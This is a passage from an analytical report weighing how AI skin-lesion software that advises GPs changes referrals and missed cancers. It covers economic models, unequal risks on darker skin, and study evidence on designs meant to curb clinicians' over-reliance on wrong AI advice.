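Let S be the software's sensitivity and T its specificity. The software labels a share (1 − S) of the cancers benign, and the GPs' right plans for those fall by 30 points:

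extra missed cancers = 600 × (1 − S) × 0.30

The software is right about a share T of the harmless lesions and wrong about the rest:

referrals avoided = 9,400 × (0.22T − 0.28(1 − T)) = 9,400 × (0.50T − 0.28)

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra missed cancers | Referrals avoided | Avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 9 | 658 | 73 |
| 90% | 70% | 18 | 658 | 37 |
| 95% | 60% | 9 | 188 | 21 |
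| 95% | 50% | 9 | 282 more referrals | – |

By the 32-to-1 ratio that NICE's 3% threshold implies, the software in the top row is clearly worth using, the software in the second row is barely worth using, and the software in the other two rows does more harm than good.

Referrals rise if specificity is below 56%, because GPs add more referrals after false warnings than they drop after correct reassurance. If one missed cancer counts as much as 32 avoided referrals, and sensitivity is 95%, specificity has to reach about 62% before the avoided referrals outweigh the missed cancers. Published estimates for DERM range from 42%, which is below both thresholds, to 73%, which is above both. At 42%, the GPs would make 658 more referrals and still miss nine more cancers.

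The results also depend on how often GPs choose the right plan without the software. If they did so as often as in the experiment, they would unnecessarily refer about 4,420 people and miss 30 cancers without the software. With the software in the top row, they would unnecessarily refer 3,760 people (15% fewer) and miss 39 cancers (30% more).

Not everyone would accept a ratio of 32 to 1, so decision curve analysis, the method behind the earlier prostate biopsy example, repeats the weighing at several thresholds. At each threshold, it divides the number of avoided referrals by the implied ratio to get an equivalent number of cancers found, then subtracts the cancers missed. At a 3% threshold, 658 avoided referrals are equivalent to finding about 20 cancers. Nine cancers were missed, so the software does as much good as finding 11 more cancers with no extra referrals.

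| Referral threshold | Implied ratio | 95% sensitivity, 70% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 60% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | −2 | −11 | −7 |
| 2% | 49 to 1 | +4 | −5 | −5 |
| 3% | 32 to 1 | +11 | +2 | −3 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | +26 | +17 | +1 |

A GP who considers a missed cancer 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral would reject all three versions. A sixth of the GPs in the 2025 study by Kostopoulou and colleagues held a similar view and would accept 90 or more referrals to find one cancer.

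### Which assumptions matter most

The 6% prevalence is probably too high, because it describes patients whom GPs have already decided to refer. At 2%, the software in the top row would lead to three extra missed cancers and 686 avoided referrals, or 229 avoided referrals for each extra miss. A prevalence of about 3% fits best, because GPs with the same initial plans as those in the experiment would then find cancer in about 6% of the people they referred, as GPs do nationally. At 3%, the software would avoid about 150 referrals for each extra missed cancer.

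Suppose training or better design halved the damage from wrong advice, to 14 points for harmless lesions and 15 for cancers, while GPs responded to correct advice as before. At the original 6% prevalence, they would miss four or five extra cancers and avoid 1,053 referrals, or 234 avoided referrals per extra missed cancer. But if GPs instead became half as willing to follow any advice, the original totals for missed cancers and avoided referrals would both halve, and the ratio would stay at 73 avoided referrals per extra missed cancer.

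The figure of zero gain for correctly flagged cancers affects the result most. The software flags 570 of the 600 cancers, so if its warnings raised the share that GPs refer by 1.6 points, GPs would find nine more cancers and offset all nine misses. In the experiment, the share of GPs who chose the right plan for the one hard-to-interpret cancer rose from 80% to 84%, a change of two GPs. Averaged over the four correctly flagged cancers, the gain is one point, which would cut the net loss from nine cancers to about three. Micocci and colleagues calculated that the smallest difference their sample could reliably detect was 6.5 points, so the experiment could not distinguish a gain that cancels the harm from no gain.

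The DermaSensor simulation by Ferris and colleagues provides a rough check on the formula. For a device with DermaSensor's low specificity, the formula predicts that correct decisions on harmless lesions will fall by 18 points, and they fell by 12. It also predicts that the share of cancers referred will fall by about one point, but that share rose by nine. The doctors in the simulation initially referred 82% of cancers, so they had more room to improve than GPs who already refer 96% of everyday cancers. Still, the formula's assumption that correct warnings never help is probably too pessimistic.

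The next table shows the value of a one-point improvement in each input, starting from 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity and counting each cancer as equal to 32 referrals.

| Input improved by one percentage point | Direct effect | Value in referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans for correctly flagged cancers | 5.7 cancers | 182 |
| Right plans after a correct "benign" label | 66 referrals | 66 |
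| Sensitivity | 1.8 cancers | 58 |
| Specificity | 47 referrals | 47 |
| Right plans after a false warning | 28 referrals | 28 |
| Right plans after a false "benign" label | 0.3 cancers | 10 |

Resistance to false reassurance comes last because only 30 cancers receive a false "benign" label. Specificity matters less per point than sensitivity, but it is much less certain. Estimates for DERM span 31 points, a difference of about 1,450 referrals. Specificity therefore largely determines whether referrals fall, and the GPs' response to correct warnings largely determines whether that reduction comes with more missed cancers.

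The result also depends on carrying over changes in percentage points rather than proportional changes. Only 32% of the GPs began with the right plan for the falsely flagged lesion, and nearly all of those GPs abandoned it. If 62% had started with the right plan, as they did for everyday harmless lesions, and the same proportion had abandoned it, the share with the right plan would have fallen by 54 points. Referrals would then rise by about 80 instead of falling by 658. The lower starting point is plausible, since lesions that software mistakes for cancer probably look alarming to GPs too, but one photograph is not enough evidence to establish it.

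Even if the lesions were typical, 50 GPs are too few to give precise figures. If their answers are treated as independent, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 20 to 1,300 for the 658 avoided referrals and 5 to 13 for the nine missed cancers.

### Delayed melanomas and delayed basal cell carcinomas

The 6% figure excludes basal cell carcinoma. Walton and colleagues review an economic model by Skin Analytics and the Exeter Test Group in which 5.9% of referred patients have a high-risk cancer and another 6.9% have a basal cell carcinoma. In the model, DERM has a sensitivity of 90% for basal cell carcinoma.

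With those proportions, the cohort would include 690 basal cell carcinomas, and the software would label 69 of them benign. If GPs responded to these labels as they did to the mislabelled melanoma, they would miss about 21 extra basal cell carcinomas as well as nine high-risk cancers, but would avoid 610 referrals. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much a delayed basal cell carcinoma matters compared with a delayed melanoma.

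| Harm of a missed basal cell carcinoma, relative to a high-risk cancer | Referrals avoided per high-risk cancer or equivalent |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| One-tenth | 56 |
| Half | 32 |
| Equal | 21 |

At half the harm, the software only breaks even at NICE's ratio. Most people would probably choose a much lower weight, because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads. But Walton and colleagues point out that some types invade muscle and bone if undiagnosed, which can be particularly damaging on the head and neck, and that advanced tumours can be more likely to return after treatment. A patient whose small tumour on the nose could have been removed in a simple operation may need reconstructive surgery a few years later.

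The harm of missing a melanoma also depends on how long it goes undiagnosed. Walton and colleagues describe two earlier models with very different assumptions about this. One concerns MoleMate, a handheld scanner with software that advises GPs on pigmented lesions. In that model, an undiagnosed cancer has a 10% chance of being found each year and a 10% to 20% chance of progressing by at least one stage. The other concerns VivaScope, an imaging system for lesions that remain doubtful after examination with a dermatoscope. In that model, the yearly chance of discovery is 35%, and every missed melanoma is found within five years. Leaving deaths aside, 59% of missed cancers would still be undiagnosed after five years under the MoleMate assumptions, compared with none under the VivaScope ones.

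These rates are based largely on expert opinion and assumption, because researchers cannot ethically leave known melanomas untreated to see how they grow. A "missed cancer" in the cohort could therefore mean anything from a few weeks' delay, if the patient acts on good safety-netting advice, to a death that an earlier referral would have prevented.

### What the economic models count

Economists combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year at half that quality is 0.5. A typical model of a skin cancer test sorts patients by whether they have cancer and whether the test finds it. It then follows each group year by year, adding up costs, illness and deaths.

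In the DERM model, a patient assessed by DERM alone costs the NHS £445, compared with £497 for a patient who goes straight to a face-to-face appointment. DERM also adds 0.0069 QALYs, about two and a half days of full health. Having a dermatologist check the patients DERM would discharge costs another £21 and adds 0.0008 QALYs, or about seven hours. This is roughly £24,700 per QALY, within the range of £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE usually accepted at the time. On these figures, the human check might be worth paying for even though it cancels many of the discharges.

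Walton and colleagues doubt several of the assumptions behind these results, and the company did not give them a working copy of the model to test. In the model, a patient with an undiagnosed basal cell carcinoma suffers no harm, and the NHS avoids or postpones about £557 of treatment. The model also counts the scar that treatment can leave as a loss of health. Missing these cancers therefore appears to save money and improve health, so a test that misses more of them looks like better value.

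The model also raises the sensitivity of a dermatologist's face-to-face assessment to 99% if the patient has first gone through DERM or a remote review. Walton and colleagues found no evidence for this increase, and they think it probably explains much of the health gain. The model uses a cost of £507 for a biopsy and related surgery, including a lymph node biopsy, while they suggest an NHS reference cost of £257 for biopsy and excision. The higher cost increases the estimated saving from each avoided biopsy.

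The value assigned to a patient's anxiety matters just as much. The DERM model deducts 0.505 from quality of life while a patient waits for a result, which removes about half the value of each day. At that rate, 17 people waiting six weeks together lose the equivalent of one year of healthy life. The VivaScope model deducts 0.008 for a six-week wait for a biopsy result, apparently as a total for the whole wait, so it would take 125 people to lose the same amount. The choice between these figures could reverse a judgement about whether a given number of avoided referrals justifies one missed cancer.

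MoleMate is the closest of these systems to advisory AI in general practice, and its cost-effectiveness model favours more referrals. In a trial of 1,293 patients at 15 English practices, GPs using MoleMate correctly referred 98.4% of the lesions that specialists chose to biopsy or monitor, compared with 95.6% under usual practice. Specificity was lower with MoleMate, at 82.1% compared with 89.2%. The model estimated an extra cost of £18 per patient for a gain of 0.01 QALYs, or £1,896 per QALY, which is very good value by NICE's standards. But it left out anxiety and scars from unnecessary biopsies, so it understated the harm of the extra referrals.

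In the VivaScope model, by contrast, most of the benefit in diagnosing melanoma comes from avoiding biopsies. Doctors in that model cut out 67% of doubtful lesions, though only 15% were melanomas. Walton and colleagues note that modellers have some control over whether sensitivity or specificity appears more valuable, since they choose which consequences to include and what each one costs.

Published savings figures should therefore come with their assumptions. Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* gives an estimated return of £2.30 for every £1 spent and an estimated saving of £86 per case, well above the £52 in the company's own model. Neither savings figure applies to a GP who uses software before deciding whether to refer.

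### Whether other patients get the appointments

All the models that Walton and colleagues reviewed leave out what may be the largest benefit, the specialist time freed for other patients. Including it would require modelling how patients join and leave waiting lists over time.

In the cohort, the software in the top row avoids 73 referrals for each extra cancer missed. If one in 73 of the freed appointments led to an equally important earlier diagnosis for someone else, the harm and benefit would balance. About a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are diagnosed outside the urgent route, and NHS England says in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* that up to 48% of malignancies are found through the routine pathway.

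If that third of cancers is among the roughly 480,000 non-urgent dermatology referrals each year, 4% to 5% of those patients have cancer. The 658 freed appointments could then bring forward the diagnosis of about 30 cancers. This estimate is generous because some cancers that bypass the urgent route are found in other ways. The benefit of seeing a patient a few months sooner may also be smaller than the harm of missing a melanoma.

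The appointments also have to reach those patients. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report*, GPs in England made about 762,400 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2024 to 2025. If every GP used the software and behaved as in the cohort, with a cancer prevalence of 3%, there would be roughly 107,000 fewer unnecessary referrals a year and 700 more missed melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas. But according to Skin Analytics, urgent referrals are growing by 11% a year, and growth at that rate would cancel out the reduction in about a year and a half. People on the routine list might wait no less than they do now. They would probably have waited even longer without the software, but that benefit is hard to see in a hospital's records.

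Other parts of the service can also limit the benefit. In a simulation of an NHS teledermatology service, Hoogenboom (2026) found that when initial triage was faster, the next major constraint was the laboratory examination of tissue samples. If more clinic appointments lead to more biopsies, patients may wait for the laboratory instead of the dermatologist. NICE has produced a template that hospitals can use to compare the cost and clinic hours of DERM, teledermatology and face-to-face appointments. Clinic hours are a better measure of capacity than discharges, but a hospital would still need to record who used them.

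### Unequal risks

Fewer referrals mostly benefit different patients from the ones they harm. A patient with a harmless mole avoids a worrying wait, and a patient with severe psoriasis may see a dermatologist sooner. A patient whose melanoma is mislabelled as harmless gets neither benefit and may lose years of life. Comparing total avoided referrals with total missed cancers shows whether the overall effect is favourable, but leaves open whether it is fair to the patients who are harmed.

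Darker skin is the clearest example. NICE reports that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma are 20 to 30 times more likely in people from White ethnic groups, so researchers have few cancers on black or brown skin for testing software. If, for illustration, sensitivity were 80% on darker skin instead of 95%, a person with darker skin and cancer would have a 6% chance of losing a correct referral because of the software, four times the 1.5% chance for other patients with cancer.

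The ratio of avoided referrals to missed cancers would not reveal this. If only 0.3% of suspicious lesions on darker skin were cancers, the GPs would miss about two extra cancers per 10,000 lesions and avoid 698 referrals. That is nearly 390 avoided referrals per missed cancer, far more than the 73 in the main example. The software would look best in the group where it finds cancer least reliably, because so few of that group's suspicious lesions are cancers. A fair assessment therefore has to report, for each group, the risk to people who have the disease.

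Unaided care may be unequal too. Skin Analytics told NICE that clinicians are less accurate on darker skin, and that Black and Asian patients more often end up on non-urgent lists, where some wait up to 12 months. Software with lower sensitivity on darker skin could still reduce this inequality if GPs were even less accurate without it, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether they are. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and still requires a healthcare professional to check DERM's results for these patients.

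### The case for accepting some missed cancers

GPs will miss some cancers, with or without software. In the cohort, GPs working alone miss 30, and they could miss none only by referring all 10,000 patients. Thousands more people without cancer would then compete for the same appointments, and those with cancer would wait longer. By setting its threshold at 3% instead of 1%, NICE accepted that some cancers would fall below it.

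That argument shows that some missed cases are acceptable, but not that nine more would be. NICE also published its reasons for the threshold and answered objections. A manufacturer makes a similar choice when it sets the cut-off for a "benign" label, but patients may never learn about it.

NHS England and Skin Analytics both base their arguments on the shortage of specialists. Skin Analytics told NICE that England had only 32 dermatology training posts in 2023 and that training takes at least seven years, so hospitals cannot quickly hire enough dermatologists to clear the backlog. A clinician at the first NHS trust to offer teledermatology for urgent skin referrals said that, after seven years of refining the service, the trust still had a routine waiting list of more than 4,000 people and was using costly private help. Another respondent, commenting on a draft that would have limited DERM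 to research, said further studies could be unethical because they would delay an effective technology.

Waiting harms people, and counting only the cancers missed by software leaves out those missed because nobody had time to look. But the shortage of specialists justifies using software only if the software frees their time, which NICE says researchers still need to measure. Skin Analytics also has a commercial interest in the answer. NICE's final decision to allow DERM in the NHS while researchers collect the missing evidence seems reasonable for an autonomous system used after referral, but it provides little support for using software to stop GPs from referring patients.

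### The case against

One objection is that benefits to many people cannot compensate the person who is harmed. A woman whose melanoma goes untreated gains nothing from the 73 other people who avoided a hospital visit.

A defender of the software can reply that none of these patients knows before the consultation which group they will be in. Each patient in the cohort has about a 9 in 10,000 chance of having a cancer missed because of the software, and about a 658 in 10,000 chance of avoiding an unnecessary referral. Someone who considers a missed cancer 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral would accept that gamble for their own sake. People accept similar gambles when they decline a scan for a headache that is almost certainly harmless.

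This reply is persuasive only for patients whose risk is close to average and who know about the gamble. The man with the growing mole scores four on NICE's checklist, so his chances are worse than those of most people in the cohort. Patients also seem reluctant to rely on software without a specialist. Walton and colleagues describe a study of another skin system in which 98% of patients also wanted an expert physician's opinion. A GP is a physician but not an expert in skin lesions, and a patient may not realise that the GP's reassurance comes mostly from the software.

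Another objection is that the GP has a duty to the patient in the room. If the GP considers only that patient, the harm from an unnecessary referral is a few weeks of worry, a trip to hospital and perhaps a scar. That might justify a referral threshold of 1% or lower, at which all the versions of the software in the cohort do more harm than good. NHS GPs have some responsibility for how the service uses its appointments, and the GPs in the 2025 study by Kostopoulou and colleagues took harm to the NHS or society into account. But a GP who withholds a referral partly for the sake of other patients should be able to say so openly, and telling the patient only that the software's result was benign leaves out that reason.

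A saving also cannot justify a missed cancer if a safer method could have achieved it. Hospitals could query urgent referrals that do not meet NICE's criteria, and O'Neill and colleagues concluded that doing so would carry little risk. Remote review by dermatologists could save more, although NHS England says its effect on capacity is limited because it uses the same scarce staff as hospital clinics. That shortage is a good reason to want software that works without a dermatologist, but a hospital should first find out how much it could save by the safer methods.

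These objections are much weaker if the software also helps GPs find cancers they would have missed. With a gain of more than 1.6 points on correctly flagged cancers, patients with cancer would be better off as a group, and the health service would not be freeing up appointments by harming them. Some individuals would still be worse off because the software mislabelled their melanoma, even though it caught other people's. Doctors accept that kind of trade-off when they adopt a better test, and it is much easier to defend than sending more people with cancer home so that fewer people without it go to hospital.

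## Designs and working practices that limit over-reliance

In the hypothetical cohort of 10,000 lesions, GPs using the most accurate software made 658 fewer unnecessary referrals but missed nine more cancers. A safeguard improves this trade-off only if it leads GPs to reject more of the software's wrong labels while still accepting most of the right ones.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

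A GP who writes down a plan before seeing the AI's label has to examine the mole first. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this order matters in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They randomly assigned 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors to judge photographs of skin either before seeing an AI's answer or with the answer already on the screen. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they had seen its answer first. Xu adds in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that the doctors deferred particularly strongly when they saw the answer first and it came with a written explanation.

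A trial with a very accurate system instead gave some support to showing doctors the AI's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% if they then consulted the model, and 85% if they saw its answer at the start. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored nearly 90%, so following it closely usually helped. The researchers planted no wrong answers, so the trial could not measure the harm from seeing a wrong answer first.

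Both results make sense if people follow advice more closely when they see it first. For GPs using skin software, the greatest danger is a rare false "benign" label, which is a good reason to have them decide before they see the software's advice, even if they then avoid fewer unnecessary referrals. Doctors in the trial who answered first spent about a minute longer on each case, but they were writing out several diagnoses with evidence. A GP might only need to tick "refer", which would be quicker.

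The GP should also keep the plan hidden from a chatbot, because a second opinion that echoes the first is worth little. Doctors who answered first in the trial pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to disregard them, but in a sample of 58 cases its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them and 3% if it had not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that what the doctor enters can lead the model to good advice or harmful advice. Software that analyses only a photograph does not have this problem.

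*Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* suggests a lighter measure, requiring the clinician to acknowledge the AI's output before anything further happens. That would stop the software from acting alone, but a GP can click to acknowledge the output without forming their own opinion.

Having GPs record their own plan before they see the AI's output is weak protection against over-reliance. In the experiment by Micocci and colleagues, all the GPs chose a plan first, and 16 of the 38 who were right about the melanoma still abandoned theirs after seeing the output. The record may be more useful afterwards, because it shows which patients the GP would have referred without the software.

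### Showing how sure the software is

A diagnostic label alone doesn't show how close the case was. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion for which DERM gives a 95% probability of a harmless mole and a 5% probability of melanoma, and which it labels as melanoma to be safe. A GP who saw those percentages and referred patients when the risk of melanoma was above 3% would still refer this one. But seeing the percentages could change the GP's decision about a lesion labelled benign.

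In the earlier table of 1,000 lesions, 661 were labelled "benign", including three cancers. If a confidence score marked 50 of the 661 as borderline, including two of the three cancers, and GPs referred all 50, they would catch two more cancers and refer 48 harmless lesions. That is 24 harmless lesions for each cancer, which is worthwhile at NICE's implied ratio of 32 to 1. GPs would still miss the third cancer, which was labelled benign with high confidence, so displaying the score helps only to the extent that wrong labels have lower confidence scores.

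Evidence is mixed on whether people use such information well. Leroy and colleagues cite research in which explicit signs of uncertainty helped people trust an AI appropriately. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, readers of X-rays became less accurate after seeing a heat map and recovered when they saw the AI's verdict with a confidence percentage, but because the verdict and percentage appeared together, it is unclear which one helped. In the study by Xu and colleagues, lay people who saw only a prediction and its confidence still lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

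### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

In theory, an explanation lets people recognize a wrong answer because the reasons given for it are bad. Xu and colleagues compared four displays by asking lay participants to judge 12 photographs as melanoma or harmless mole, with help from an AI that classified ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by a language model.

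| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have made people more likely to follow the AI without improving their judgement. The written explanation gives higher total accuracy than the prediction alone unless the AI is wrong in more than about 42% of cases. But that calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm, and most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

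The language model rarely described features that weren't there, but it tended to treat ambiguous ones as if they met the textbook criteria. For an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma, the explanation was that one half did not match the other. This was plausible, and a lay person has no way of knowing how lopsided a harmless mole can be. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

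The doctors in the study did best with the prediction alone, and Xu and colleagues describe experienced doctors as resilient to the AI's mistakes. This is only limited reassurance, because the doctors had to name the disease from a wide range of skin conditions, and without the AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice therefore had very few correct answers to change. A GP deciding whether to refer a possible melanoma is usually right without the AI, so wrong advice could change many more correct decisions.

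Other studies have not found explanations to be a dependable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. It also cites an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm of biased AI advice.

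### Withholding advice when the system is unsure

A developer could reduce the harm from wrong advice by programming the software to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, which computer scientists call selective prediction. Most tests of this method have been simulations that assume a person who gets no advice decides as if the software did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

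The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease). A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three separate decisions for each patient. The AI scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100.

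Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without the AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every score, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that was wrong. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. To make the filter imperfect, they also hid a few correct scores, about 11% of all those hidden. Clinicians in this group had to confirm that they understood a hidden score was not a verdict and that they should judge for themselves.

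The results below cover only the decisions for which the filter would hide the score.

| | Clinician alone | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the incorrect scores recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. All of the recovery came from fewer unnecessary treatments. Clinicians still left out needed treatments as often as when they saw the incorrect scores, and significantly more often than when they worked alone.

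Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken "defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen for the other conditions may have drawn their attention away from the hidden one. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, so they were not simply putting in less effort.

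Wrong AI scores lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians. This group regained 13 points when the AI withheld those scores. Physicians lost 10 points and regained 2. In both groups, false negatives stayed 10 or 11 points above the level without AI. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

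Skin software usually gives a single result, so no other scores would distract the GP. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, people saw either all of an AI's output or none, and withholding it reduced the harm. But a GP who sees no result could still be reassured, thinking that the software would have flagged a real melanoma. Real software would also catch fewer wrong scores than the filter in this experiment, which caught them all because the researchers already had the answers.

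A stricter rule would send every patient without a result to hospital. Suppose the software in the cohort withheld its label for one lesion in ten, and these lesions were typical of the whole group. GPs would then refer about 500 more people with harmless lesions than if they had judged those lesions themselves. The original reduction of 658 referrals would shrink to fewer than 100.

### Advice that can only add referrals

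One-way advice is a simpler protection against false reassurance. The software's advice may lead a GP to refer a patient, but not to drop a planned referral. The GP records a plan before seeing the software's label, and if the plan is to refer, the referral goes ahead whatever the label. A "benign" result would not change the plan for the man with the growing mole.

Dermatologists seem to favour this rule already. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy an apparently benign lesion if an AI called it malignant, while 73% said a "benign" result would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they found suspicious. However, these were only predictions of their own behaviour, and the GPs studied by Micocci and colleagues, who had less skill, often accepted false reassurance.

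In the cohort, one-way advice would prevent all nine of the extra missed cancers, but it would also lose every referral avoided through a correct "benign" label. False warnings would remain, and would add about 790 unnecessary referrals if GPs responded to them as in the experiment. At one cancer per 32 referrals, GPs would have to find 25 of the 30 cancers they miss when working alone to justify those extra referrals. One-way advice therefore suits doctors who miss many cancers. The American doctors in the DermaSensor simulation failed to refer 18% of cancers, and with the device they referred only about eight more harmless lesions for each additional cancer.

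General-purpose chatbots might increase referrals even more. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research in which language models tended to recommend more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did. A chatbot's advice can also reach the doctor through the patient. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a randomised experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large Chinese hospital, in which some patients could consult a chatbot before their visit. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and each change in treatment was in the direction the chatbot advised. A chatbot that tended to recommend referral could presumably raise referrals in the same way.

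### When a score arrives unasked

The cohort shows how many GPs change their plans, but not why. For *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty* (2025), Burns, Shephard and colleagues interviewed nine GPs in Cornwall, four of them trainees, about risk information that appears without their asking for it. The GPs talked through three invented patients who seemed to be at low risk, and in almost every case planned no urgent action. The interviewer then revealed a worrying result: an early-warning score suggesting sepsis, a blood test suggesting a clot in the lungs, or a cancer risk score suggesting lung cancer.

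The new score became the focus of the consultation. One GP said "you probably have to do something about it", and another said it led to defensive medicine, "which feels awful". Defensive medicine means ordering tests or referrals to protect the doctor from complaints rather than to help the patient. The GPs had often already considered the serious illness and privately dismissed it, but now they had to discuss it with the patient and justify doing nothing. One worried that if the patient turned out to have sepsis, anyone investigating would find the score in the notes. Another admitted they would be more cautious with a patient who seemed likely to sue.

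Some GPs overrode the score after finding that none of the measurements behind it was far from the patient's normal level, or after asking a colleague, which also gave them a witness. Others shared the decision with the patient. Burns and colleagues suggest showing a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A range of 1% to 6% would reflect the uncertainty better than "3%", but it includes the referral threshold, so a cautious GP would probably still refer.

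The study shows how a score puts pressure on GPs, but not how often they give in to it. Four of the nine GPs already knew the interviewer, and the researchers wrote the cases so that the score contradicted the GP's view and waiting was not an option. A referral that feels defensive may also find a cancer, but the study could not test this because the patients were invented. Still, one-way advice would routinely put GPs in the situation these cases describe. A GP who overrides a warning leaves a record of doing so, while one who follows it is unlikely to face a complaint.

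### A specialist check, or software after the referral

A dermatologist could instead check photographs of the patients a GP decides not to refer because of a "benign" label. Unlike one-way advice, this keeps some of the savings. A health service could also let GPs decide on referrals without the software, then use it only on the patients they refer, as hospitals do with DERM.

The table applies each arrangement to the cohort, using software with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In it, the dermatologist detects 97% of cancers and clears 72% of harmless lesions, which is the accuracy NICE cites for reading photographs.

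| Arrangement | Harmless lesions seen in hospital | Cancers sent home | Photographs for a dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP alone | 4,420 | 30 | 0 |
| Software advises the GP | 3,760 | 39 | 0 |
| One-way advice | 5,210 | 30 or fewer | 0 |
| Advice, with a check on dropped referrals | 4,170 | 30 | 1,460 |
| Software after referral, no check | 1,330 | 59 | 0 |
| Software after referral, with a check | 2,200 | 31 | 3,120 |

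The check on dropped referrals prevents nearly all of the extra missed cancers but reduces the number of avoided referrals to only about 250. If checking a photograph takes 5 minutes and an appointment takes 15, as in the earlier example, the dermatologist spends about 120 hours on photographs to save 63 hours of appointments, so the hospital loses capacity even though patients avoid some trips.

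After referral, the same check saves about 300 hours, because the software's false warnings no longer add patients and only leave in place referrals the GP has already made. Without a check, the software keeps the most people out of hospital but nearly doubles the number of people with cancer who are sent home. GPs had been worried enough to refer all of those extra patients.

These figures make using software after referral look better than it is. They are calculated as if the software could assess every lesion and every "benign" label led to a discharge, but the hospitals using DERM discharged far smaller shares of their patients. The calculation also treats the dermatologist's mistakes and the software's mistakes as unrelated.

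GPs may not want the software to be used later, outside primary care. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, most of the GPs interviewed wanted the technology in primary care and worried that placing it elsewhere could undermine their role as gatekeepers. They also thought it more efficient to assess a lesion in one consultation than to book a separate appointment for photographs. A single consultation would be more efficient if the GPs' decisions with the software were good enough not to need checking.

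### Training on the software's mistakes

If 6% of lesions are cancer, as in the cohort, a GP who receives 100 "benign" labels a year would see a false one about every two years. A training session with 20 false labels would show GPs about as many as they would otherwise see in a whole career. The session could include melanomas with little pigment, blurred photographs and lesions whose history should have outweighed the label, so that GPs learn that the software fails and in which cases.

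There is little evidence that training reduces over-reliance. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still misled physicians who had received AI training. It also misled participants in a study by Choudhury and colleagues, even though they got feedback after every case. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology staff with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided judgements. This suggests that teaching GPs to read skin lesions might reduce over-reliance more than teaching them about software.

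A GP who sees 20 false labels in an afternoon of training may come to distrust all labels and go back to referring every patient. The session should therefore include plenty of correct labels, and the trainers should test whether GPs afterwards reject more wrong advice while still accepting correct advice.

### Safety-netting for patients who stay at home

Safety-netting can shorten the delay in diagnosing a cancer that a GP has missed, though it cannot prevent the miss. If missed cancers were discovered at the MoleMate model's rate of 10% a year, about seven of the nine extra missed cancers in the cohort would still be undiagnosed after two years. At the VivaScope model's rate of 35% a year, about four would be. None of the experiments described so far measured how far good safety-netting could raise the rate of discovery.

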